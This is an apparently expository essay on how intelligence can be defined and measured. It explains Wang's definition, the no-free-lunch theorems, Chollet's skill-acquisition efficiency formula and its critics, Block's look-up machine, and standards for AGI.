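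Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", which makes the unknown part of the definition.

He contrasts this with ordinary computation, in which a programmer defines a problem exactly, finds a procedure that solves every instance of it, and runs the procedure. This approach fails if the problem has no exact definition or known procedure, or if the procedure takes too long. A system has insufficient knowledge when it has no method for solving a problem perfectly, and insufficient resources when it lacks the means to carry out the solution. People often face such problems and still manage reasonably well.

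Wang's working environment imposes three conditions:

- **Finite computing power.** The system's speed and memory stay roughly constant. Every real machine satisfies this, but Wang also requires the system to manage its resources, for example by deciding what to think about first.
- **Real-time demands.** New tasks can arrive at any moment, and solutions lose value as time passes. A correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late.
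- **Openness.** The system cannot restrict what people tell it or ask it to do, as long as the input is in a form it can take in. It should respond reasonably to a job beyond its present skills or to evidence that contradicts its beliefs.

The woman with the espresso machine meets all three if she has to leave for work in twenty minutes and someone may phone at any time to ask for anything from a spare key to tax advice.

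Insufficient resources are different from limited ones. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making with limited information and time. Wang thinks limited resources are too weak a condition, because they may still be sufficient for some problems. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but enough for every sum it accepts. Openness prevents a system from succeeding by accepting only the problems it can already solve.

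Wang uses "adaptation" for the attempt to adjust, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a driver learns that the bridge is the fastest way to work, and one morning it is closed. Her habit makes her late, but it is still an adaptation because it is reasonable given her past experience. On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which is called instinct in animals and computation in machines. Fixed abilities are often better in a stable environment, where they are simpler and use fewer resources. In a chaotic environment, nothing works. Intelligence has the advantage only when the environment changes, but not too fast or too radically.

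Satisfying Wang's definition is different from learning efficiently. A program that masters any new game from three examples, but computes for a year after each one and accepts no interruptions, uses its experience very well but fails his real-time condition. A slow learner that copes with a stream of unexpected demands satisfies the definition, though perhaps only to a low degree. However, Wang does think a system can be more intelligent by adapting more efficiently, as well as by acquiring knowledge in more forms or reorganizing it in more complicated ways.

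Wang also answers Legg and Hutter's argument that a definition of intelligence should leave out resource limits. He says that every intelligence test he knows has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is roughly what AIXI does. This is a good point about how people ordinarily use the word, but Wang's definition is hard to turn into a score. To judge whether an adjustment was reasonable, an examiner would need to know the system's whole past experience, and Wang himself doubts that a fixed set of problems can test intelligence.

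### Bennett: completing more tasks

In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) starts from Wang's idea and looks for an exact way to compare systems. For Bennett, a task combines a body, an environment and a goal. If system A completes every task that system B completes and some others as well, A is more adaptable. Efficiency contributes to adaptability because a system that learns from fewer examples or uses less energy can complete tasks that a less efficient one cannot.

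The comparison needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If one robot can cook but not sew and another can sew but not cook, neither is more adaptable. Bennett also ties his standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to people, requiring a system to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist.

Bennett objects to both Chollet's and Legg and Hutter's measures because they treat intelligence as a property of software. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's belief that the mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. A program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment, which includes the people who judge the result. The same program may succeed in one robot body and fail in another. A tester can partly avoid the problem by using the same hardware and environment for every program, but the resulting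 ranking holds only for that combination.

He also advises preparing for the unknown by choosing the least specific rule that still meets the requirements, whether or not it is the shortest. In experiments on binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% compared with preferring simple rules. Binary arithmetic is a very small domain, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others.

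### The no-free-lunch theorem

The **no-free-lunch theorems**, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that no learner can do well under all possible conditions.

Suppose there are three mushrooms, each either edible (E) or poisonous (P). A learner sees the correct labels of the first two and guesses the third. One learner, the copier, guesses that the third has the same label as the second. Another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite. There are eight possible ways to label the mushrooms:

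| First two labels | Third label | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, E | E | right | wrong |
| E, E | P | wrong | right |
| E, P | E | wrong | right |
| E, P | P | right | wrong |
| P, E | E | right | wrong |
| P, E | P | wrong | right |
| P, P | E | wrong | right |
| P, P | P | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and no other learner can do better or worse. After the first two labels, two possibilities remain. The third mushroom is edible in one and poisonous in the other, so any guess is right in exactly one of them.

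Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove the general result. If all labellings are equally likely, every learner has the same average error rate on the examples it has not seen:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of possible labels. The error is 50% with two labels and 90% with ten. On this assumption the past contains no information about the future. If the sky has been blue for a thousand years, it is just as likely to be green tomorrow.

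Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that under another version of the theorem, which does not average over problems, every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner succeeds perfectly. The copier, for instance, always fails when the labels alternate. A definition of intelligence that refers to unknown conditions therefore has to list the tasks that count or give them weights.

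The averaged theorem does not show that general learning is hopeless, because the real world is not a random choice among all possible labellings. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the theorem's assumption absurd when applied to real situations. A general learner needs the world to have some structure, but nobody has to specify the type of structure in advance.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data have such structure. Almost all random labellings are impossible to compress, but they found that trained neural networks could greatly compress the labels in most of the real datasets they tried. They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, into images. Networks designed for vision still generalized well on these images, although the tables had no spatial structure. People presumably collected these datasets because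 they expected to find patterns, so the results are better evidence about problems that interest people than about all the problems in the universe.

Structure alone doesn't guarantee success. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if simpler labellings are more likely, some learner can beat random guessing, but they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. They also describe a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with what it has seen. Suppose it has to label the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If it sees only the first eight strings, all labelled 0, it will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. It would very likely find the right rule from a random selection of examples.

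### Whether one scale can cover every agent

Chollet agrees with Legg and Hutter that a learner needs assumptions about its problems. Legg and Hutter say that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to their measure because they give simple environments more weight. Chollet also accepts that the theorem's uniform average does not describe our universe, which is a specialized environment because of its particular laws of physics. They disagree about whether a single scale can measure every kind of intelligence.

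Chollet's case relies heavily on the premise that human intelligence is specialized. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or to plan more than a few years ahead. They can fit shapes together very well in two dimensions, less well in three, and effectively not at all in four.

His most striking example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. When there are few cities, people quickly find nearly optimal routes by eye. *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006) reports two experiments in which people also looked for the longest route. People did significantly worse at this than at finding short routes, and significantly worse than a simple rule that always goes to the furthest remaining city. The researchers had reasoned that a general spatial ability would serve both tasks equally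 well, so the result suggests a specific, inborn ability to find short routes.

However, the experiments show more about what people see at a glance than about what they can learn. The furthest-city rule fits in one sentence, and anyone with a ruler could follow it. Chollet acknowledges that tools and cooperation make people more general, but he considers the gain incremental, which seems to understate it. According to the essay on general intelligence, people have built machines that let them fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale.

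Even if human intelligence is highly specialized, a universal scale could still exist and give people a middling score. Legg and Hutter were prepared to accept such a score. Chollet's argument therefore also depends on his premise that people cannot yet meaningfully assess intelligence outside the range of human tasks. Psychologists validate an intelligence test by checking whether it predicts things people value, such as success at school. People also tend not to see intelligence in complex behaviour unlike their own, such as the camouflage of an octopus. Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

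Legg and Hutter think mathematics can provide a neutral frame. All the general models of computation proposed turned out to be equally powerful, which suggests to them that computation is a fundamental concept and not a product of one culture. A measure based on it should therefore favour no species, although the choice of reference machine still affects the ranking. They also concede that someone might prove a different no-free-lunch theorem that limits every computable agent, which would suggest that their definition is too broad, but they knew of no such result in 2007.

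**Universal psychometrics**, a programme proposed by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, likewise aims to test people, animals and machines on one scale. Hernández-Orallo had earlier developed the C-test, which grades puzzles by a computable measure of complexity. Continuing "a, d, g, j" (with "m") has a complexity of 9, and continuing "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (with "g") has a complexity of 12. Although the grading is mathematical, solving the puzzles requires knowing the order of the alphabet, which supports Chollet's view that human knowledge easily gets into a test that is meant to be neutral.

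Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues reject both positions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They agree with Chollet that people are specialized, but say he contradicts himself by calling human intelligence "general" in a limited sense. They think AI should aim to learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and to learn useful skills that people lack. They argue against a universal scope because a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But a system doesn't have to learn every task separately, because one method can serve many tasks that share a structure. Legg and Hutter's weights also make all but a limited number of environments nearly irrelevant to the score.

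Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”*, LeCun said that human generality is an illusion, citing people's weakness at chess. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize somewhat, but argued that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

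Neither argument settles much. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, but someone would have to write the programs, so being able to compute something in principle is not the same as being able to learn it. Nearly all possible functions are as patternless as a list of coin tosses. Counting the ones people can't learn treats all functions as equally important, which is the same unrealistic assumption the averaged no-free-lunch theorem makes.

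The two kinds of scope differ less in practice than they appear to in the argument. Chollet allows that machines could have a broader scope than people, and researchers can weight Legg and Hutter's formula towards human environments by choosing a suitable reference machine. Someone testing a system today has good reason to start with human tasks, because people can check the answers and take the same test. But such a test does not measure abilities that people lack, such as a bat's ability to navigate by echoes.

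## Acquiring skills efficiently

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". A system scores highly if it needs little prior knowledge and little practice to gain skill at tasks where the final test differs from the practice. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, his has separate terms for what the makers built in and what the system learned.

### The learner and the program it produces

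Suppose the woman in the rented flat writes a card of instructions for the next tenant. In Chollet's terms, she is the **intelligent system**, making coffee with the machine is the task, and the card is the **skill program**.

The task has a state, such as the amount of water in the tank. This state produces the next situation and changes after each response. The intelligent system also has a state, which includes everything it remembers. One of the system's rules produces skill programs, and another revises its state after each round of feedback.

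During the **training phase**, the system writes a skill program, which responds to a situation. The task returns feedback, and the system revises its state and writes a new program. The woman drafts a card, tries it, tastes the coffee and rewrites the card. Chollet calls the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback a **curriculum**. When training ends, the system writes a final program.

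In the **evaluation phase**, that program does the task without the system's help, just as the next tenant has only the card. The program can record information and adjust its behaviour, but only in ways the system wrote into it, such as "if the coffee is too weak, use more beans".

The card has the skill and the woman has the intelligence. Chollet compares this difference to the one between a road, which connects two places, and a road-building company, which can build another road to somewhere new. The division suits machines better than people, because the woman would go on learning while she used her own card, but in the formalism, learning stops when the test begins.

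### Generalization difficulty

**Generalization difficulty** (GD) measures how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have sufficed in training. It compares two ideal programs, which nobody needs to have written. One is $S$, the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the evaluation phase. The other is $R$, the shortest program that would have performed best in the training phase. Chollet first defines

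$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid R)}{K(S)}$$

where $K(S)$ is the algorithmic complexity of $S$, and $K(S \mid R)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $S$ when given $R$. (Chollet writes $H$ instead of $K$.) If $R$ already passes the test, almost nothing remains to be added and GD is close to 0. If $R$ is no help at all, GD is 1. If $S$ is 100 bits long and someone who had $R$ would still need 30 bits to produce it, GD is 0.3.

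Chollet describes GD as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training solution "explained", but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained. The rest of his argument is consistent with the formula, since he says a task with high GD requires behaviour very different from the simplest behaviour that worked in training.

The simplest program that fits past data can be a bad guide to the future. Chollet illustrates this with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if $x$ is greater than 0". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would succeed, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. The short rule discards the training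 points' exact positions, which were not needed to fit the training data but would have been needed to label the next point correctly.

The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not that longer rules are generally better. The two training points give no reason to prefer either rule, and if the label of −0.1 had been false, the shorter rule would have been right and the longer one wrong.

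There may also be more than one shortest rule. Chollet mentions another, which rounds $x$ up to a whole number and answers "true" unless the result is zero. It agrees with the first rule on all three points but gives the opposite answer at −1.5, so GD can depend on which rule counts as $R$.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) gives a more general reason for caution: a rule's simplicity depends on how it is written, while how well it generalizes depends on what it does. In a programming language with a one-symbol command for "greater than −0.3", a rule that gets all three points right would also be the shortest.

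This first version of GD ignores what the system knew at the start, so it covers only system-centric generalization. For developer-aware generalization, Chollet adds the initial system $M_0$, which includes its memory and its rules for learning:

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid R, M_0)}{K(S)}$$

If engineers have built the answer into the system, $M_0$ supplies most of $S$ and GD falls towards 0. His final measure uses this version.

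### Priors and experience

The term for priors is the fraction of the solution that the initial system already supplies:

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid M_0)}{K(S)}$$

If $S$ is 100 bits long and someone who had the initial system would still need 80 bits to produce it, $P$ is 0.2.

The term for experience adds up what the training data could have taught the system at each step:

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \big[\, K(S \mid M_t) - K(S \mid M_t, D_t) \,\big]$$

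Here $M_t$ is the system just before step $t$, and $D_t$ is the situation, response and feedback it receives at that step. The expression in brackets is the number of missing bits that a perfect learner with the same memory could get from the new data.

$E$ counts only information that is relevant to the solution and new to the learner, not hours or examples. Repeating a demonstration that the left lever releases steam adds nothing to $E$ for a learner who remembers it, but counts again for one who failed to take it in. Slow learning therefore increases $E$, because the same information remains new for longer.

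### The combined measure

Chollet combines these terms as follows:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{average}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the required level of skill and $\omega_T$ is a weight that reflects the value of that skill. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability of curriculum $C$. GD and $E$ depend on the curriculum, $P$ depends on the task, and all three depend on the system. Roughly, each task contributes the expected value of skill × GD / (priors + experience).

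The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill. A system that succeeds under 60% of the likely curricula therefore gets 60% of the score it would get if it always succeeded. In another version of the formula, Chollet replaces the required skill with the highest skill the system can reach on each task.

Other researchers accept the idea without giving a formula. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) say that an agent is more intelligent if it achieves more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge, but they don't specify how to measure or weigh these factors. Chollet allows that other measures may be valid, so dividing by the plain sum of priors and experience is one reasonable choice among several.

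### Three learners compared

In an invented example of how the terms interact, three systems learn one task, and each always reaches the required skill. Task value, skill and the probability of the curriculum all equal 1, so the score is GD / ($P$ + $E$).

| Learner | Priors $P$ | Experience $E$ | $P + E$ | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B (slow) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
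| C (starts with more knowledge) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Suppose the solution is 100 bits long, and learners A and B both start with 20 of those bits. Learner A takes in everything relevant the first time, so it needs only 80 bits of experience. Learner B misses things and has to see them again, so it needs 140. Repeating examples doesn't change the shortest program that fits them, so the generalization difficulty (GD) is 0.5 for both learners.

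Learner C starts with 80 bits of prior knowledge and needs only 20 more from experience, none of which it wastes. Its total of priors and experience is the same as A's. It scores lower only because its prior knowledge already covers most of the difference between training and test, which reduces its GD from 0.5 to 0.1. In this formula, built-in knowledge that saves an equal amount of experience lowers the score through the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged.

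### Why priors and experience add up to at least 1

All three learners have totals of at least 1 because, apart from some small constants, no deterministic learner that ends with the shortest solution $S$ can have a total below 1.

At the start, $K(S \mid M_0)$ bits of the solution are missing. At each step, the system computes its new state from its old state and the new data. Computing rearranges information but cannot create information about $S$. The new state therefore leaves at least as many bits missing as the old state and the data together did:

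$$K(S \mid M_{t+1}) \ge K(S \mid M_t, D_t) - c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. This follows from a rule that *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) calls the simple triangle inequality. A program can produce $S$ from the old state and data by first computing the new state and then producing $S$ from that, so the shortest program for the job can't be much longer than those two parts combined.

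The number of missing bits therefore cannot fall at any step by more than the experience counted at that step. If the learner finishes with $S$, the number has fallen from $K(S \mid M_0)$ to about zero. Total experience must cover that fall:

$$E \ge \frac{K(S \mid M_0)}{K(S)} = 1 - P \quad \text{(constants aside)}$$

and so $P + E$ is at least about 1. The constant applies at every step, so a long curriculum with a very short solution may leave a good deal of slack.

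The learner has to be deterministic because a random guess might happen to be right. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a theorem that limits such luck. The probability that a random process gains $d$ bits of information about something is at most roughly $2^{-d}$, or about one in a thousand for ten bits.

The amount by which $P + E$ exceeds 1 measures how much information the learner wasted. A learner that wastes none scores the GD of the task. GD can't be greater than about $1 - P$, because someone who has both $R$ and the initial system needs no more extra information than someone who has the initial system alone. Learner C, with priors of 0.8, could have scored at most about 0.2 on this task. Engineers therefore can't raise a system's score by replacing its experience with built-in knowledge.

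The limit also means that scores from different scopes are not comparable. A perfect learner might score 0.9 on one set of tasks and 0.1 on another where training resembles the test more closely.

However, $S$ is seldom the only program that passes the test. A learner may reach the same skill with a longer program that works very differently and contains little information about $S$. Since $P$ and $E$ count only information about $S$, the total for such a learner could fall below 1 and its score could rise. For the same reason, the formula might assign few priors to a system with an unusual ready-made solution. The formula is most reliable when all good solutions to a task resemble each other.

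### The choice of programming language

In *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue with a former student, Gurevich (2024) calls Chollet's formalization unconvincing and notes that Chollet proves no theorems about his quantities. Gurevich's main technical objection concerns the choice of programming language.

A change of language alters any algorithmic complexity by at most a constant, but GD is a ratio, and adding a constant to its numerator and denominator can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, $K(S \mid R)$ is 1 bit and $K(S)$ is 100 bits, so GD is 1/100. In a language where every complexity is a million bits greater, they become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 bits, and GD is almost 1.

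The effect on the whole formula is even larger. Suppose every program in the new language must begin with the same million-bit header. The header cancels out of the differences that define $P$ and $E$, but the formula now divides those differences by 1,000,100 instead of 100. For the three learners above, again with a 100-bit solution, the scores become about 10,000.5 for A, 6,250.3 for B and 10,000.1 for C. Learner B still scores much lower because it is slow, but C's head start now barely lowers its score.

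Nobody would seriously choose such a language. The student in the dialogue proposes fixing one language with as little built-in information as possible, and Gurevich agrees that this would work in principle. The problem also shrinks as solutions get longer. If $S$ were a billion bits long, the header would raise a GD of 0.01 only to about 0.011. The formula therefore works better for large programs than for small puzzles, even though small puzzles are easier to study.

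### Putting numbers into the formula

Even with a fixed language, the score can't be calculated, because no program can compute the algorithmic complexity of every string. Gurevich adds that no program can even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error. Such a program could subtract the margin from its estimates to identify strings that were certain to be highly complex, which would lead to the same contradiction as an exact calculation.

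In practice, a researcher can compress a program and use the compressed length as an upper limit on its complexity. These limits constrain $P$ and $E$ only loosely, because $P$ and $E$ are differences between complexities. If one complexity is at most 100 and another is at most 80, their difference could still be almost anything from −80 to 100.

Chollet uses the definition mainly as a guide to designing tests. It implies that a fair comparison must control for what each system knew beforehand and how much practice it had. He then proposed guidelines for tests and a test of his own. Similarly, Gurevich doesn't think Chollet's approach really depends on algorithmic complexity, and says other authors also typically use the theory as motivation and inspiration rather than applying it literally.

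Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried to replace each term with something a computer can calculate. Their systems read a request in English, such as one to search Google and save the results, and write a program as a diagram of connected boxes. The performance score measures how similar that diagram is to a correct one. Generalization difficulty (GD) depends on the distance between the correct diagram and the nearest one in the training set. Experience is the logarithm of the computing used in training. They found no fair way to measure priors, so they treated them as a constant.

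One study measured the "g-index" of four language models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families after further training on examples from 16 kinds of task. The smallest model, with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), scored highest, at about 7,900. A model with 1.5 billion parameters performed slightly better, at 0.708 against 0.697, but its g-index was only about 6,400 because it had used twice as many examples and about 46 times as much computing.

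The models rank differently by efficiency than by skill, as Chollet intended, but these results are weak evidence about intelligence in his sense. The test programs were very similar to the training programs, with an average distance of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. All four models had already learned from large amounts of text, which the constant for priors doesn't account for. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also based some of the numbers in their formula on trends in their own experiments. They leave open whether human priors, which took thousands of years to build up, should count as infinite.

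Gurevich also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition. Valiant, who has a rival theory of what he calls "educability", replied that Chollet does have a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Fluid intelligence is the obvious candidate, but no one can calculate the formula's scores and compare them with people's results on tests of fluid intelligence, so only argument supports the correspondence. Gurevich doubts that all of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

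### No credit for finding a simple rule

Even if someone could calculate every term, the formula would still give some correct generalizations a score of about 0. In the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the shortest program that fits the given numbers also gives the correct next one, so in Chollet's terms $R$ and $S$ are the same program. GD is therefore about 0, and so is the score of a person who continues the sequence correctly. An astronomer who discovered a short, permanent law of planetary motion would also score about 0.

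Chollet accepts the principle behind this. He argues that intelligence is more than curve-fitting, and that a system that always produces the simplest program consistent with its data can succeed only at tasks with no generalization difficulty. But finding the simplest program may be extremely difficult, and no general method for it exists. GD measures how much information separates $R$ from $S$, and ignores how hard it is to find $R$.

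The objection affects Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, which he published with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Pfister and Jud describe this as finding the simplest rule that fits the examples. So if each puzzle counts as a separate task, its GD is close to 0, even though the best program in a 2020 competition solved only 21% of the hidden puzzles.

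An examiner can avoid this result by treating the whole collection as one task, with the published puzzles as training and the hidden ones as the evaluation. The shortest program that solves the published puzzles would probably fail on many hidden ones, so GD would be well above 0. But the score then depends on how the examiner divides the material into tasks, which the formula doesn't specify.

### Computing time, energy and risk

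The difficulty of searching for a rule would show up as computing time, which Chollet's formula leaves out, as Legg and Hutter's does. Chollet acknowledges this and lists several kinds of efficiency that a fuller definition might include:

- the computing that the intelligent system uses to produce a skill program
- the computing that the skill program uses when it runs
- the delay before a skill program is ready
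- the energy used in learning and acting
- the danger involved in gathering experience

He left them out because he thought using information efficiently was the most useful target for AI research at the time. He also argued that it is often a proxy for the others. An animal that learns to hunt after three attempts uses less energy and runs fewer risks than one that needs thirty.

The substitution works less well for machines, which can make up for few attempts with a lot of computing. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) instead measures how much AI models improved at chess, Go and Hex per dollar spent on learning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved at a rate of 298 percentage points per $1,000, compared with 57 for Fable. These figures depend partly on what each company charges, so a price cut could make a model look like a better learner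 even if the model had not changed. The paper therefore treats its measure as dependent on the test procedure and does not offer a universal ranking.

Another way to measure efficiency is to count a player's moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around Chollet's tests, equates the efficiency of a player's actions with learning efficiency. Moves are easy to count for both people and machines, but the count leaves out the computing a player does between moves.

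Chollet's formula leaves out risk, so a robot that breaks a leg while learning to walk can score as well as one that learns the same amount without damage. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends his measure to living things and credits improvement only while the system keeps itself in working order. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) goes further by including finite energy, time and memory in the definition of intelligence, much as Wang does with insufficient resources.

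Combining energy, time and experience in one number requires deciding how many joules or seconds count as much as one bit of experience. There is no natural ratio, and a hospital and a games company would probably choose different ones. This is a practical argument for Chollet's decision to measure only information and let others report energy and time separately.

### Task values and a fresh start for every task

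The weights $\omega_T$ already require a similar judgement. Skill at chess and skill at making coffee are measured in different units, so someone has to decide how to value one against the other. If one system learns chess more efficiently and another learns cookery more efficiently, the weights may determine which is more intelligent. Chollet calls these values subjective and treats every score as relative to a chosen scope. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reference machine also determines how much each environment counts, but its influence is harder to see.

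The formula also evaluates each task from the same starting state $M_0$ and averages the results, so it doesn't follow a learner from one task to the next. Suppose a woman learns Spanish and then Italian. If the examiner returns her to her original state before Italian, as the formula does, nothing she learned from Spanish can help her. The examiner could instead treat her state after learning Spanish as a new starting point. Her Spanish would then count as priors, her GD for Italian would probably fall, and she could get a lower score for Italian than someone who learned it from scratch just as efficiently. Either way, she gets no credit for having learned Spanish in a way that made Italian easier.

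## Skill already held and the ability to gain new skill

In Chollet's formula, a learner gets no credit for what she already knows, and knowledge that bears on the task can even lower her score. His reason for leaving held skill out can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, engineers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance.
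2. Skill gained in this way does not carry over to new tasks.
3. Intelligence does carry over to new tasks.
4. Therefore, skill at a task is not intelligence.

### Testing the premises

Chollet calls this "buying" skill, and illustrates it with a very simple learner. It records each situation it meets and the right action for it, and in a new situation it copies the action from the most similar one on record. Developers can generate unlimited practice for a video game, so the records will eventually cover nearly everything that can happen in it. The program then plays superbly, but it can still handle a new situation only by copying the action from the most similar old one.

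A large amount of data isn't always enough to produce skill. Chollet himself cites a finding that 30 million driving situations were too few to teach a neural network to drive a car from examples. The first premise holds when engineers know the rules of a task or can produce as much practice as they like. Otherwise, good performance is better evidence of intelligence.

For the second premise, he points to OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found strategies that reliably defeated it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. The premise is too strong, though, because skills sometimes carry over, as when knowing Spanish helps someone learn Italian. The argument only requires that skill gained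 through extensive training may fail to carry over, because if a system can be skilled and still be helpless at anything new, skill doesn't guarantee intelligence.

The third premise looks like a stipulation, since people often call someone intelligent because of what they can already do. Chollet replies that nobody is born knowing chess. A strong human player must have learned it, using an ability that would have let them learn many other skills, so a person's skill is good evidence of intelligence. This doesn't hold for a machine that became skilled in another way. Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer did something impressive, critics said it wasn't really thinking. Chollet thinks these critics had a point, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who wrote the program.

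With the weaker second premise, the argument shows only that skill at a task is not enough for intelligence. Skill could still be part of intelligence, just as passing the theory test is required for a driving licence but isn't enough to get one.

### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines an extreme case of skill supplied in advance. Programmers give a machine a list of every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one side always responds sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far.

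This machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and merely displays the intelligence of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. He thinks a machine would have its own intelligence if its programmers had given it general methods for learning and solving problems, just as a child's intelligence is her own and not her parents'.

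Block argues that looking inside the machine doesn't change the meaning of "intelligent", because our ordinary concept already allows performance to mislead us. He gives the example of a man named Jones, who seems to be a genius until we learn that he is playing two chess grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Legg and Hutter's answer to the same kind of example shows that they would accept the machine as intelligent.

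Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The list would then hold $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to give the right answer even for machines that nobody could build. If the definition also required the machine to avoid this explosion in size, it would no longer depend on behaviour alone.

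This is a good reply about the concept, but the size of the list matters a lot to a tester. If nobody can write the list, a system that answers enough unpredictable questions must be doing something other than looking up answers. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorization the best argument against such tests, but introduces a paper by the same author titled "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

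Block's machine would also pass many tests of learning. Its list includes conversations in which the judge explains a newly invented card game and then plays it, and the machine plays sensibly in all of them. By Chollet's definition it scores about zero, because its makers built in every solution, but an examiner who saw only its behaviour could not know this. Tests of new skill therefore also depend on nobody being able to prepare for everything.

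### Standards that count held skill

Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) describe what a system can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this standard whether it learned the work quickly or slowly. The standard suits employers and governments, who mainly want to know which jobs a machine can do, and wages roughly measure what each job is worth.

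Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value. A capable system may also earn nothing because the law or public opinion prevents its use, while the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. OpenAI now gives the term AGI less prominence. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but leaves out the definition. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a move away from AGI and towards present-day questions of power.

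Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose "levels of AGI" instead. The lowest level, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The higher levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" means at least as good as the median adult, "Expert" means at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" means at the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everybody. They rate narrow and general systems separately, with Deep Blue as an Exceptional narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an Emerging general one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality is not all or nothing. They suggest five degrees of it, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

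The levels are a compromise between the two views. Morris and colleagues want to judge capabilities rather than the processes behind them, which favours skill already held. But they also consider the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, so a system that couldn't learn would not count as general, however many skills it had.

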